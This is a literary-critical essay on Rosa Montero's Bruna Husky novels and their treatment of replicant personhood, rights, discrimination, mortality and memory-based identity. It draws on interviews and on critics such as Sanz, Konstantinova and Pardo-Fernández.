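# Rosa Montero's Bruna Husky novels on the personhood and rights of artificial beings

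## Who is Bruna Husky, and why did Montero make her a replicant?

Bruna Husky is a private detective in the Madrid of 2109 and the heroine of four science-fiction novels by the Spanish writer Rosa Montero. She is a technohuman, a human-like being grown quickly from stem cells in a company's laboratory for a particular kind of work, in her case fighting. Most people in the novels call technohumans replicants, or reps, after an old film, and often mean it as an insult. Technohumans think, suffer, fall in love and hold jobs. They also know that they will die about ten years after they start to live. Montero uses Bruna to explore who counts as a person, what rights a manufactured person should have, and what remains of someone whose childhood was invented by another person.

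Montero, born in Madrid in 1951, is a journalist and novelist. Ramón García's *Tears in Rain by Rosa Montero* (2024) credits her with more than 2,000 interviews for the newspaper *El País*, where she has written since 1976. She published her first novel in 1979 and won Spain's National Prize for Letters in 2017.

The series began with *Lágrimas en la lluvia* (2011), which Lilit Žekulin Thwaites translated as *Tears in Rain* (2012). In it, replicants go mad and kill because someone has forced tampered memories into them, and Bruna traces the deaths to a plot to turn humans against technohumans. In *El peso del corazón* (2015; *Weight of the Heart*, 2016), she investigates an international corruption scheme while looking after a girl named Gabi. In *Los tiempos del odio* (2018), for which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Montero, Rosa* lists no English edition, she searches for the missing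 police inspector Paul Lizard as the world drifts towards civil war. Montero closed the series with *Animales difíciles* (2025), which Barcelona City Council's *Rosa Montero* translates as "Difficult Animals". Bruna, now in the small body of a calculation rep, a model built for mental work, investigates an attack on a company that keeps human brains alive in tanks.

The stories are set from 2109 to 2111 under the United States of the Earth, a world state that the old nations formed after discovering three alien civilisations. Technohumans make up about fifteen per cent of its population. Sanz (2017), in *Human and Nonhuman Intersections in Rosa Montero's Bruna Husky Novels*, reports that the sea has risen two metres and flooded 18% of the Earth's surface, most large wild animals have died out, and people who cannot pay the tax on clean-air zones live in polluted ones.

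### How a technohuman lives and dies

Montero describes the origin and biology of technohumans early in the first novel, in an encyclopedia entry that Bruna's friend Yiannis Liberopoulos, an archivist, is editing. A Brazilian company called Vitae produced the first technohuman in 2053, intending them to work in mines on Mars and two of Saturn's moons. By 2057 manufacturers offered four lines: mining, calculation, combat and pleasure, the last of which later became illegal. In Bruna's time, a committee with equal numbers of humans and technohumans decides each year how many to make and with what specifications. Each technohuman gestates for fourteen months and emerges as an adult, twenty-five years old in body and mind, with vertical pupils like a cat's and an implanted memory of growing up.

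Because gestation costs so much, a new technohuman owes the manufacturer up to two years of work in a speciality the company chose. Bruna spent hers as a soldier. The company then releases the technohuman with modest "settlement pay" and about eight years left to live. At a physical age of around thirty-five, the cells start to divide wildly, a sort of cancer takes over the whole body, and the technohuman dies within weeks. Nobody has found a cure for this disease, called Total Techno Tumour (TTT). When a forensic doctor examines Bruna's neighbour Cata Caín, he records her age as 3/28, meaning three years since activation and a physical age of twenty-eight.

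Bruna keeps count of how long she has left to live. The first novel opens late one afternoon as she wakes with a hangover and remembers that she is going to die, though not now. She calculates that she has four years, three months and twenty-nine days left, so she has been alive for about five years and eight months. Two days later, in a morgue at three in the morning, she thinks of Merlín, her partner, whom she accompanied through his last days of TTT, and the count comes to her again, now four years, three months and twenty-seven days. At the end of the second novel, seven months less a day after the first one opens, she has three years, eight months and thirty days.

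Bruna counts down the days to her death more precisely than the disease allows. Eva Cosculluela, who reviewed the fourth novel in Heraldo de Aragón's *El mundo de mañana* (2025) and again in Turia's *La furia de vivir*, gives technohumans exactly ten years, and many readers probably come away with the same impression. But in Yiannis's entry the tumours appear "more or less" at thirty-five, and Ramón García notes that near the end of the first novel Bruna learns of replicants who have lived for up to three decades. She has no fixed date of death, so she counts down from the usual lifespan. The narrator calls this daily subtraction an obsessive routine, which seems about right, since it reflects her state of mind as much as her physical condition.

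### Where the character came from

Martín Rodrigo's *Interview with Rosa Montero*, which *El Periódico* published when the fourth book came out in 2025, reports that Bruna Husky was first the name of Montero's avatar in Second Life, an online virtual world whose users move about as figures of their own design. Montero began to imagine Bruna on paper in 2007. She evidently had Second Life on her mind in those years, because a main character of her 2008 novel *Instrucciones para salvar el mundo* is a frustrated doctor who spends his days there. Montero has named a different source for making Bruna a replicant. The avatar may also have suggested the idea, but this is only a guess, based on the fact that an avatar, like a technohuman, starts out as an adult with whatever past somebody gives it.

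Montero told the critic Germán Hesles that *Blade Runner* is by now a modern myth, and that she had taken "the two most powerful ideas" of the American novelist Philip K. Dick: the androids have a date to die, and they have memory implants. Ridley Scott's 1982 film is based on Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Hesles interviewed Montero some time after the first Bruna Husky novel appeared in March 2011, and he quotes the interview in *Bruna Husky*, a set of slides on the book.

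In the same interview, Montero said that nothing in Bruna is autobiographical, but that she recognises herself in Bruna's rage at death and fury to live, which she sees as two sides of the same coin. She called Bruna the character closest to her of all those she had written, and was glad not to have killed her off.

In *The Stories Choose You*, a 2017 conversation with Armenteros, Montero again named Bruna as the character she feels closest to, even though Bruna is an android. She said that death and what time does to people are obsessions in all her books. In *Escribir ficción forma parte de mi manera de ser*, she told Corroto (2018) that her novels are existentialist and deal with time and death, and that science fiction is a very powerful metaphorical tool for talking about humankind. She also pointed out that her second novel, from 1981, was already futuristic, so Bruna was not quite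 the late turn to the genre that Sanz describes. In an elDiario.es interview on 14 January, she told Garcia Higueras (2025) that she writes to try to lose her fear of death.

Montero may have arrived at these reasons after the fact. She insisted to Armenteros that writers don't choose their stories or characters, and that stories choose their writers. If so, she never decided that a replicant would serve her purposes. However, her remark about taking two ideas from Dick does sound like a decision, and her explanations are consistent across interviews and always put death first.

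### What Montero changed in Dick and *Blade Runner*

Montero credits Philip K. Dick, but critics give more weight to the film *Blade Runner*. Pardo-Fernández, in *Rosa Montero's Replicant*, takes it as the starting point of the series, and Sanz thinks it influenced Montero more than Dick's novel did. Their view is plausible, because Dick deals only briefly with the androids' short lives, whereas in the film the replicants return to Earth to seek longer ones. The title *Lágrimas en la lluvia* also comes from the replicant Roy Batty's dying speech in the film.

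In both earlier works the main character is Rick Deckard, who hunts runaway androids and kills them. He is human in Dick's novel, but Scott's film leaves some viewers unsure whether he is. Montero makes the replicant the detective and tells most of the story from her point of view. Hesles calls Bruna the first non-human detective in Spanish literature. Ramón García places her and Deckard in the tradition of hard-boiled detectives descended from Raymond Chandler's Philip Marlowe. Bruna fits it well because she drinks too much, has few savings and keeps nearly everyone at a distance. Hesles also says that crime novels often have a countdown, but that this one measures the detective's life and has nothing to do with solving the case.

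Along with the viewpoint, Montero changes how easily artificial people can be recognised. Dick's androids pass for human, so Deckard needs a test, which measures empathy towards animals. Montero's technohumans have vertical pupils that identify them at a glance, and Bruna has to disguise herself to infiltrate a party of human supremacists. The novels are therefore more concerned with how people behave once they know what someone is than with detection.

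Some of the old uncertainty about who is human remains among the replicants themselves. In the opening scene Cata Caín tries to strangle Bruna, shouts that she is human and has a son, and tears out her own eye because she believes replicants put it there. Somebody has convinced Caín, who is a replicant, that she is human, whereas the android Rachael in *Blade Runner* has to learn that she is not.

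Sanz argues that Montero reverses Dick's empathy test by making the replicant the one who best identifies with animals. Her main example is Melba, a polar bear that engineers recreated from stored genetic material after the species had drowned. Melba swims alone in a tank in Madrid, and near the end of the first novel Bruna presses her palms to the glass and for an instant sees herself floating beside the bear. The scene only partly supports Sanz. Bruna recognises her own situation in Melba, that of a manufactured female of about the same age with no company, which is different from the concern for another creature that Dick's test is meant to detect. The bubi, a greedy little alien that Bruna takes in as a pet, may be the stronger case. She treats it roughly at first and slowly comes to care for it, although she avoids attachments because of her short life.

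Montero also changed the cause of the early death. In Scott's film, the manufacturer builds a four-year limit into its replicants as a safeguard in case they develop emotions of their own. In Montero's novels, the ten-year lifespan is a technical limit that nobody chose. The first technohumans lived for about five years, and engineers have since doubled that but have been unable to extend it further. Batty can confront the man who designed him, demand more life and, on hearing that nobody can lengthen it, kill him. Bruna has no such person to confront, because her life is cut short by a disease that receives little research funding.

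David Hebblethwaite, who reviewed the English translation for Strange Horizons, accepts that Montero distinguishes her replicants from the film's. But he finds the borrowed future so familiar that she hardly needs to describe it, and he calls Bruna "largely an empty vessel", tough and alcoholic with a flat personality. If he is right, Montero gains rather little by telling the story from the android's side. The first chapter gives some grounds for disagreeing, because Bruna's reaction to the mutilated Caín is unpleasant, quite specific and hard to call neutral. Holding Caín in her arms, Bruna is furious with her for having done this in *her* flat, then understands her, because she knows self-hatred too.

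### Two readings of the ten years

The short life of technohumans could stand for everyone's. Humans also die without having agreed to it, and technohumans just have less time and know roughly how much. Or the short life could be an injury done to them. On this view, companies bring people into existence for their labour, take up to two years of it (a fifth of their lives), and leave them to an illness that society sees little profit in curing.

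The novels contain plenty of evidence that the replicants' short lifespan is an injury. In the war of 2060–61, when replicants fought for their first rights, one human faction wanted to keep fighting until the replicants, who live only five years, died out. In the first chapter, Bruna compares a human woman with perhaps fifty years ahead of her to a technohuman who might have a few months. It is hard to read Bruna's early death as everyone's fate when most of the people around her will live much longer. Unlike human mortality, the replicants' short lifespan is also a wrong done by the companies that make them.

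Montero's interviews nevertheless support the first reading fairly clearly. She shares Bruna's rage at death, and when she explains why Bruna matters to her, she talks about time, fear and humankind in general, and hardly mentions technohumans as a wronged class. She ends her interview with Garcia Higueras by saying that the world will end, but not today, and that life is beautiful and one has to enjoy it. This is nearly how the first novel opened fourteen years earlier, with the world in place of Bruna. Cosculluela reads the series in the same way, and takes even the new body in the fourth book as a metaphor for human ageing.

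However, *Entrevistas a María Reimóndez, Rosa Montero y Julia Otxoa* (Cibreiro, 2016) introduces Montero as a writer of political and ethical themes as well as existential ones, and Sanz cites that interview for Montero's view that the environmental crisis is far more serious than people think. So the social half of the novels is deliberate. Still, an author's reasons for inventing a character do not limit what happens to the character afterwards. Montero seems to have started from a fear she shares with her readers, and then given it to someone whom other people had made, used and let go. Readers who have counted the days with Bruna are likely to object to that treatment.

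Montero has called these her most realistic books, referring at different times to their craft and to their subject. She told Hesles that anyone who invents a plausible world a hundred years off has to think through every detail and keep it coherent, whereas in fantasy, which bores her, magic takes care of everything. By 2025 she was emphasizing the subject, telling Garcia Higueras that the Bruna books are not dystopias, that their world is like ours and no worse, and that they are about human beings and the darkness in them. Ursula K. Le Guin, whom Montero counts among her teachers, similarly saw science fiction as an attempt to describe what is actually going on.

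Ramón García calls the setting dystopian, understandably, since so much land is under water and breathable air is for sale. But Montero's description of the books fits poorly with her own account of Bruna. If the books are realistic about human beings, they are presumably also realistic about how human beings treat those they have made for work, and then Bruna's ten-year lifespan cannot be only a metaphor for everybody's death.

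## What rights do technohumans have, and how are they discriminated against?

Technohumans have been legally equal to humans for eleven years when the first novel opens in 2109. Their makers first used them as slaves. Montero (2011) uses the encyclopedia entry that Yiannis is editing to explain how this changed, so a few dry pages near the start contain most of the political history.

### From slave labour to the Constitution of 2098

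The first technohumans worked in mines in space and on Earth, and on farms in the deep sea. According to the entry, nobody at the time imagined that they might have any control over their own lives. In 2060 a platoon of combat replicants went to Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, to put down a revolt by the miners, who were replicants too. The soldiers joined the miners instead, and together they killed every human in the colony. The uprising spread and became the rep war, which lasted sixteen months and killed many on both sides.

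The replicants were far fewer than their opponents, but on average they were stronger, tougher and more intelligent. In October 2061 a replicant philosopher, Gabriel Morlay, took over as leader and proposed a truce. The talks nearly failed many times. Some humans condemned slavery and campaigned for a settlement, and their enemies called them *chuparreps*, roughly "rep-suckers", for doing so. Other humans wanted to fight on until the replicants died out, but the rebels had spoiled this plan by seizing several production lines and making more replicants.

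The Moon Pact of February 2062 ended the war in exchange for a set of rights, which the entry does not list. Morlay never signed it because he had died a few days earlier, at the end of his short lifespan. Technohumans gained more rights over the next decades, while human supremacists and opponents of segregation clashed in riots in Dublin, Chicago and Nairobi. The Constitution of 2098, the first of the United States of the Earth, recognised that technohumans have the same rights as humans. It also introduced the word "technohuman", because "replicant" had become an insult.

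### Equality with exceptions

Critics disagree about whether technohumans have the same rights as humans. Konstantinova (2017) writes in *Posthumanism in Rosa Montero's Lágrimas en la lluvia* that they earned civil rights equal to those of human citizens but remain second-class in practice. Sanz says that they do not have the same rights as humans on Earth.

Konstantinova is right about the Constitution. Two passages support the archive entry, which may be unreliable on its own because Yiannis is still correcting it and somebody later falsifies articles in the same archive to turn readers against technohumans. When Bruna calls for help for her injured neighbour Cata Caín, the man on the line asks whether the victim is human or technohuman, and Bruna tells him that the question is unconstitutional. Much later, at a hotel, she expects to hear that there are no rooms and imagines a world that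 bars reps from hotels and trams. Pardo-Fernández (2017), in *Los límites de la otredad en Lágrimas en la lluvia*, quotes the narrator's comment that discrimination between species was "still" illegal, which suggests that the protection may not last.

Sanz has a point too, although her example is weak. She cites the ban on technohumans in Cosmos and Labari, the two Floating Lands that orbit the Earth. These are separate states, so their bans are not evidence about the law on Earth. The "special regulations" in Yiannis's entry are better evidence. Only technohumans are given a false past by law, have their numbers set by a committee, and must work for their makers to repay the cost of making them.

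The law therefore declares equality and then makes large exceptions to it. Several human supremacist groups and the Radical Replicant Movement (MRR), a group of technohuman activists, have filed legal challenges to the rules, presumably for opposite reasons.

### How people treat technohumans

The emergency call shows how little the Constitution can do to protect technohumans. The first service hangs up because Bruna has no insurance number for Caín, as it would have done for an uninsured human. She then calls Samaritanos, a charity for the uninsured, which asks her the illegal question. Her objection reveals that Caín is a technohuman. Everyone knows that Samaritanos puts humans first, and Bruna, though furious, half accepts the reasoning, since a human usually has many more years left to live.

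Technohumans live such short lives partly because no one has made curing them a priority. They are fifteen per cent of the population and TTT kills practically all of them, yet research on it gets 0.2 per cent of the medical research budget, according to the first novel, as cited in Nye's *Projection of social affairs through literature in Tears in the Rain* (2020). In *Diversidad y pluralidad en el mundo hispánico*, edited by Kietrys, Marchante-Aragón and colleagues (2025), Ramón García puts the funding at one per cent of GDP. The two figures can't both be right, because the medical research budget would then be five times the size of the economy, and Nye's is easier to believe.

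It is less certain that more money would save anyone. Konstantinova mentions only rumours that TTT could become treatable. But if some replicants really have lived for decades, as Bruna hears, the usual ten years are not an absolute limit.

The inequality continues after death. Humans in the second novel have lavish funerals, while technohumans go to giant crematoria called *moyanos*, which sell any metal parts to people who need artificial limbs. Bruna visits one, hears an android's screws knocking together, and thinks that nobody kept the dead woman company or wept for her. At a human funeral in the same book, she sees no reps inside. About twenty combat technohumans are waiting outside as bodyguards, and she thinks they are like well-trained dogs.

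At the end of that novel, Bruna has lost an arm and received an excellent bionic one. She calls her friend Mirari, a violinist with a poor artificial arm, to say that Mirari will inherit the new arm when Bruna dies. Konstantinova reads this as a way for Bruna to live on in someone else. The bequest also contrasts with the *moyano*, because here the technohuman decides who gets the metal.

Nye lists many smaller humiliations. A man at the forensic institute assumes that Bruna and Caín are relatives because both are technohumans. When Bruna rescues people from a violent extremist, they are more afraid of her than of him. A client asks about her ancestors, knowing that she has none. Bruna says that only imbeciles, or egocentrics who want to set themselves apart from technohumans, still use two surnames. The remark is funnier in Spain, where most people today have two surnames, one from each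 parent.

Other people threaten reps openly. A drunk in Bruna's favourite bar promises to exterminate them like rats, and in the second novel a policeman promises to exterminate them like mad dogs. The mildest hostility may be the most believable. A speaker whom Pardo-Fernández quotes does not want reps lynched, but wonders why they can't go away and build a floating land of their own.

The Human Supremacist Party turns these feelings into a programme. Its leader, Hericio, calls replicants monsters, the children of human pride and greed, and says he even pities them. According to Konstantinova, radicalised humans in the novel demand internment camps for technohumans and an immediate end to their production. The killings in the first novel, caused by tampered memories, give such people their opportunity. The falsified archive, in which technohumans are blamed for old plagues, also helps them.

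Some people who bear technohumans no ill will also want production to end. Yiannis's entry reports their argument that making people as slave labour was wrong from the beginning, so the manufacturers should stop. Technohumans call this genocidal, and they have reason to. They cannot have children, so if the plants closed, nearly all of them would be dead within about ten years, even if no one killed them.

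In the third novel, *Los tiempos del odio*, the Human Integrity Law forbids humans to replace more than sixty per cent of their bodies, so the state regulates changes to human bodies as well as the creation of technohumans. People known as *ciborrads* break this limit, and Transhuman, the main body-replacement company, wants the law repealed. Ramón García also describes a conflict between defenders of the democratic order, followers of the would-be dictator Jan Lago, and terrorists, with the reps caught in the middle. The human brains in tanks in *Animales difíciles* go well beyond the sixty per cent limit.

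### Speciesism and the polar bear

Speciesism means treating a being worse because of the kind it belongs to. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 in a protest against experiments on animals. Sanz uses it for the hostility between humans and technohumans, which she ties to the way people talk about and treat animals. The word also appears in the first novel, where Montero's narrator ties speciesism to poverty. In a sentence quoted by Pardo-Fernández, the narrator says that fanaticism and *especismo* fed on the dispossessed and desperate. The passage concerns the "moths", poor people who leave polluted regions and live illegally in clean-air zones, mostly for their children's sake.

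The word does not fit technohumans perfectly, since they are practically identical to humans. Morlay called them a new species to defend their wish to go on existing. The claim is risky because a supremacist can agree with it and draw the opposite conclusion.

The link with animals is clearest in Melba, the cloned polar bear in whom Bruna sees herself. After the ice melted, the last known wild polar bear swam hundreds of miles until she drowned from exhaustion. A helicopter from the organisation Bears at Risk followed and filmed her. Konstantinova asks why nobody rescued the animal, and notes that the film now plays for visitors at the pavilion where the clone lives. Madrid's traditional emblem is a bear eating from a strawberry tree. The region's president wanted a new one, so bioengineers made Melba with a technique like the one that produces technohumans, and they make another when she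 dies.

In the second novel, Bruna discovers that manufacturers secretly make technohumans in series to save the cost of new designs, and she meets Clara Husky, who has the same body as her. Ramón García says each series has twelve members, in this case Husky A to Husky L. An activist tells the two women that they are just a product. As replaceable soldiers, they are in much the same position as the replaceable bear, although Konstantinova points out that the bear doesn't know it can be replaced.

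Konstantinova quotes Katarzyna Beilin and Sainath Suryanarayanan, who argue that people in the novel treat technohumans somewhat as people today treat animals. The two groups also gained legal protection in similar ways. By 2109 slaughterhouses must use anaesthesia and meat-eaters need an expensive licence, but this concern for animals grew after most of the damage was done, and only a few hundred great apes survive, on reserves. Technohumans likewise received equal rights after society had already made them to be used, and it still makes them for particular jobs.

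### Bruna's own prejudices

Bruna can be contemptuous too. The second novel begins with her waiting in a queue and thinking that humans are slow, heavy elephants and replicants fast, desperate tigers. Sanz attributes this to impatience and resentment more than to a belief in her own superiority. That seems fair, since Bruna has less time left to live than anyone around her, but she is still generalising about all humans.

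Her reaction to the alien Maio is harder to excuse. Maio is an omaá. Omaá refugees are stateless and poor, which makes them the most despised aliens on Earth. After a night out looking for sex, Bruna wakes to find that she has slept with him. She thinks of him as a *bicho*, a bug, and wants to vomit. According to Nye, she also worries that being associated with an alien will lower her social standing. To make matters worse, their intimacy now lets Maio read her thoughts.

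Bruna later finds Maio on the street and invites him in, thinking that monsters together were a little less monstrous. Mirari then agrees to shelter him, and she and Maio fall in love. Konstantinova sees this as overcoming a prejudice. Pardo-Fernández is more doubtful, noting that the novel leaves out the sex with Maio and gives Bruna a full love scene only with Paul Lizard, a human man, so the taboo partly survives. Bruna does borrow an idea from Maio in that scene, when she feels that she and Lizard are mixing their *kuammil*, the omaá equivalent of a soul. The text offers support for both critics, but taking Maio in is surely more than a change of manners, given what Bruna felt when she woke up.

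Gabi, the human girl whom Bruna takes out of a polluted zone in the second novel, is prejudiced against technohumans. She bites Bruna and says she expects nothing from a rep. In hospital, doctors find that she is dying of radiation poisoning and has been sexually abused. As an orphan she has no right to treatment, and Bruna's insurance cannot cover a child who is not her biological relative. Gabi therefore has less protection than an insured technohuman. Ramón García reports Bruna's view that the worst discrimination is by the powerful against the wretched, human or not.

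To pay for the treatment, Bruna agrees to go undercover in Labari, which bans technohumans and treats women so badly that she thinks they are worse off than technohumans on Earth. Gabi gradually becomes something like a daughter to her, and Yiannis legally adopts the girl. He also looks after Bartolo, the bubi, while Bruna is away. Together with Lizard, who was raised by a technohuman named Maitena after he lost his parents, they form a household with very few biological ties.

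### Personal change or politics?

Konstantinova's interpretation centres on this household. She argues that Montero calls for personal change, in how people accept themselves and treat others, rather than for political action and mobilisation. Maryanne Leone, whom she quotes, also values the care that Bruna, Gabi and Yiannis give one another, and concludes that marginalised beings are readier to overcome prejudice than people in power. But Leone warns that Bruna's relationship with Lizard may bring back traditional gender roles. Konstantinova disagrees and counts the couple among the novels' successes.

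Bruna's attitude to the MRR supports Konstantinova. She distrusts all political groups, and this one particularly disgusts her. Its leader, Myriam Chi, declares that she is proud to be a rep and tells Bruna that technohumans are third-class citizens. Bruna replies that thinking the whole universe is plotting against you is a kind of victimhood, and that nobody deserves credit for what chance has made them (quoted in De Sena 2024, *La vida después del Antropoceno*). Another character suspects that Bruna hates being a rep and will not admit it. If so, her rejection of the movement comes partly from shame and is a poor guide to Montero's view of politics.

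The history of the technohumans also counts against Konstantinova. They won their first rights because soldiers and miners joined forces, seized factories and found allies who campaigned among humans. Morlay then negotiated a treaty. Personal sympathy no doubt moved some of the *chuparreps*, but they turned it into political pressure. The revolt is not a simple model, since the rebels began it by killing every human on Enceladus. But it shows that in Montero's world the slaves gained legal standing through organised action, and friendship alone seems unlikely to have persuaded companies to give up their workers.

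Bruna's private solutions have limits too. Her bargain over Labari saves Gabi, but the next orphan with radiation poisoning will still have no right to a doctor. When Yiannis tells her that people must work to improve their flawed democracy, she answers that she does not have the time, which is understandable with about four years left to live. Yet Morlay, whose generation lived only about five years in all, spent his last months on a treaty whose benefits he would never see.

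Montero sounded closer to Yiannis when she presented the third novel in 2018. Ramón García quotes her as saying that democracy was in one of its worst crises and that people had to try to regenerate it. De Sena largely shares Konstantinova's view of personal change, but ends by reading the first novel as a call to face environmental problems collectively. Collective action and personal change probably suit different wrongs, since a constitution could not have made Gabi trust Bruna and a household cannot raise the budget for TTT.

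### A minority like others?

Pardo-Fernández compares the treatment of technohumans to the segregation of Black people and Mexicans in the United States, apartheid in South Africa, and the reception of African and Asian migrants in the European Union. Nye adds comparisons with Muslims in present-day America and the Jews Hitler scapegoated. Details in the novels encourage such comparisons. Bruna fears segregated trams and hotels like those of the twentieth century, and the false stories about plagues resemble the medieval accusation that Jews had poisoned wells. The two years of service resemble the indentured labour by which migrants worked off the price of their passage to the American colonies, though many of those migrants, unlike technohumans, had signed a contract.

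The comparison with racism is weaker where technohumans really do differ from humans. Racists have to invent differences to justify unequal treatment, but Samaritanos can point to a real one, technohumans' short lives. Doctors who must choose between patients sometimes consider how many years each could gain, and on that basis a technohuman would lose to almost any human under seventy. But technohumans die young partly because society has hardly looked for a cure, and that injustice does not excuse the further injustice of giving them lower priority.

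Unlike human minorities, technohumans can continue as a people only through manufacture, with a committee setting their numbers and their occupations fixed in advance. Their right to continue therefore requires someone to keep making individuals who will owe up to two years of labour and probably die at thirty-five. Technohumans now run the plants jointly with humans and hold half the seats on the committee. This gives them a say in whether their kind continues, but it also makes them partly responsible for every new technohuman who starts life owing that labour.

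## What makes Bruna a person, and the same person in a new body?

A technohuman also starts life remembering a childhood that never happened. A memory writer composes this past, much as a novelist invents one for a character. Pablo Nopal, who wrote Bruna's memories, is also a playwright and novelist.

### How implanted memory works

According to the encyclopedia entry that Yiannis edits, technohumans receive implanted memories because studies found that having a past makes them more stable and lets them live alongside humans more easily. The Artificial Memory Law of 2101 forbids altering a memory once it is implanted. Each technohuman's memories are different, but all include a version of the Revelation Scene, which most people call the dance of the ghosts. In this implanted memory, the technohuman, aged about fourteen, learns from their parents that they are a technohuman and that the parents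 do not exist.

The memories come with props such as photographs, recordings and old toys, and nearly all technohumans keep them. The narrator compares these technohumans to paralysed people who put on virtual-reality glasses and dream of walking. Bruna destroyed her family photographs and the hologram of her grandmother's 101st birthday. But she could not throw away a picture of herself at about five, her eyes already as tired and sad as they are now, or the collar of her childhood dog, Zarco, a dog she evidently misses although it never existed.

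Dealers sell extra memories illegally. In *El universo poshumano de Lágrimas en la lluvia*, Martín quotes a dealer explaining to Bruna that the user puts the thin end of a pistol up the nose, and the device takes its measurements, beeps and fires. Legal businesses erase memories, and some customers go monthly to forget a quarrel or a disappointing party. The pistol has tempted Bruna, but she has never used it. She refuses the erasing machine too, because she wants to remember her dead partner Merlín even though it hurts.

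### Memory or the body?

Nopal boasts that, because memory is the basis of identity, he is "a little god" to the hundreds of people whose pasts he wrote (quoted in Calzón García, 2020, *Ontología del tiempo y problemas identitarios desde el ciberpunk/steampunk español*). Bruna disagrees. She says she is not her memory, which she knows is fake: "I am my actions and my days" (quoted in Strange Horizons).

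Philosophers disagree in a similar way. According to the memory view, you are the same person as someone in the past if you remember that person's life from the inside. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body, and thought the result would be the prince. The body view says you are a particular living body, whatever that body remembers. Montero has not argued for either theory, so applying them to her characters is interpretation.

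Yiannis leans towards the view that memory makes someone the same person over time. His son Edú died forty-nine years ago, and he reflects that every cell in his own body has been renewed since then, so only memory connects him to the young father he was. He is wrong about the biology, because most of the brain's neurons last a lifetime. A body that replaces its parts gradually is also usually still the same body. His memory is a weak connection too, since Edú has faded from it like chalk wiped off a blackboard, and Yiannis thinks of his younger self as a friend he once knew.

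### Cata Caín and the tampered memories

The doctor who examines Caín finds a tiny blue disc in her brain, with no registration number. Caín was a victim, but Bruna, who has seen that her flat has no keepsakes after eleven months, supposes that she went out at night looking for a past she could believe in and bought a bad one. Martín explains that the tampered memory is meant to delete the Revelation Scene, the one memory from which Caín knew that her other memories were artificial. Without it, she takes her own vertical pupils for an implant. Three days after she tears out her eye, another replicant kills two technohumans and then drives a knife into one eye.

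Later the conspirators give Bruna a tampered memory too, made of salt crystals that dissolve within hours and leave no trace. It convinces her that she has a two-and-a-half-year-old son, Gummy, who will be tortured unless she kills a large number of humans with poison gas. The massacre horrifies her, but she goes ahead until Nopal finds her and restores her original memories. She relives the dance of the ghosts and remembers that she cannot have children. Gummy then fades like a dream, though she protests that he was so real, with all that love and pain.

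Human supremacists gain most obviously from the killings, but larger powers are behind the plot. Ramón García (2025) attributes the conspiracies in the first three novels to various groups of totalitarian fanatics. Cuadra (2022), in *Prosopografía y etopeya en el personaje de Bruna Husky de Rosa Montero*, says that Bruna's cases always lead back to Labari, a religious dictatorship, or Cosmos, a communist one. He considers this a weak device that lets Montero blame two tiny foreign states for the failures of a corrupt democracy. He has a point about the plotting, but the hatred that the conspirators exploit originates in the democracy itself.

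Meanwhile, Yiannis discovers that someone is rewriting the Central Archive. The two crimes are alike, since the implants change what a technohuman believes about her own past, and the forged articles change what everybody believes about the past of technohumans. Martín sees the law on artificial memory as a nod to Spain's 2007 Historical Memory Law, which recognised victims of the Civil War and the Franco dictatorship. He concludes that official history and fiction become interchangeable in the novel. That goes too far, because Yiannis could not notice the forgeries if they were no different from the truth. His own entry on technohumans also contains a change, but it only corrects a date from September to October and does not invent an event such as a plague.

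Martín also argues that a technohuman's original memories and the tampered ones work at the same level, since both are fabricated and feel equally real. They do feel equally real, but the original memories include the information that they are fictional, while the tampered ones conceal that they are fabricated.

Caín is a hard case for the memory view. If her apparent memories determine who she is, she is a human mother who never existed. Supporters of the view can answer that only memories of real events count. A technohuman's life would then begin at activation, which seems right, and the narrator similarly remarks that Bruna had never been twenty, although she remembered it. The body view doesn't need this restriction, because it treats Caín as the same three-year-old office worker throughout, whose brain someone has damaged. Still, when Nopal restores Bruna's memories, the narrator says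 that Bruna Husky was back, "whole", as if she had been away. People also say this of someone who recovers from delirium, so the phrase is only weak evidence for the memory view.

### Pablo Nopal's childhood

Memory writers normally invent memories, but Nopal gave Bruna those of his own childhood, which was dominated by his father's murder. Early in the first novel, Nopal is working through a list of combat reps, sleeping with them and crossing them off, apparently to find the one who has his memories.

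When Bruna learns the truth, she senses Nopal inside her as a frightened child and feels both disgust and tenderness. She wants to ask him about their mother and father because she is hungry for more life. By the second novel she is angrier and thinks he has made her a monster among monsters. Konstantinova describes him as part father and part brother, passing on memories as a parent passes on genes. Martín compares memory writers to parasites living through their hosts. His comparison is harsh, but Bruna never agreed to carry Nopal's grief, and the memories he gave her, unlike a parent's genes, include a murder.

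Her memories are therefore real, but they are Nopal's, with at least one exception. He must have invented the Revelation Scene, in which her parents tell her that she is a technohuman, because his own parents cannot have told him that he was one. Although he made the scene up, what she learns from it about herself is true.

Bruna and Nopal both remember the same small boy's childhood from the inside, yet they are two people, who meet and quarrel. Remembering a childhood this way therefore isn't enough to make someone the person who lived it. In 1970 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the term "quasi-memory" for a recollection that feels like one's own but may come from somebody else's life, which fits Bruna's case exactly. The memory view can still hold if it requires much more than shared childhood memories. The body view again explains the case more easily, because there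 are two bodies and two people.

A human character in the first novel plays down the difference between Bruna's past and everyone else's by saying that all memories are lies and that we all invent the past. This is partly right, but even humans who misremember their parents had those parents, while the parents Bruna remembers never existed.

### Clara Husky

Clara, the other Husky Bruna meets in the second novel, has a different set of memories. Near the end of the book, deep in radioactive Onkalo, she gives her life to save Bruna, and her last word is "Hermana" ("sister"). Bruna later takes some comfort in the thought that there will be other Huskys, D, E and F, and wonders whether humans feel this way when they look at their children.

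Konstantinova says that the two women have no genetic connection. This is hard to reconcile with their shared design, or with the passage itself, in which the narrator speaks of the stubbornness of genes. Bruna and Clara seem more like identical twins raised apart, although neither had a childhood.

On both views, Clara is not Bruna, because her memories differ from Bruna's and her body, though of the same design, is a separate one. *Intersecciones humanas y no humanas en las novelas de Bruna Husky* (Sanz Alonso, 2019), the Spanish version of Sanz's article, points out that Bruna's memories make her different from all other androids. But a person does not have to be different from everyone else. Even if Nopal had given his childhood to every Husky in the series, Clara and Bruna would still be two people, since Clara would have died at Onkalo and Bruna would have come home.

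### The second body

In the third novel, terrorists take Lizard hostage and Bruna rescues him. Cuadra says that Bruna dies as a result and that her memory chips then go into a newly manufactured replicant body. Eva Cosculluela, in Heraldo de Aragón, says that a powerful poison nearly killed Bruna and that she then received a new body. The two accounts disagree on whether Bruna died, which is the point that divides the memory and body views.

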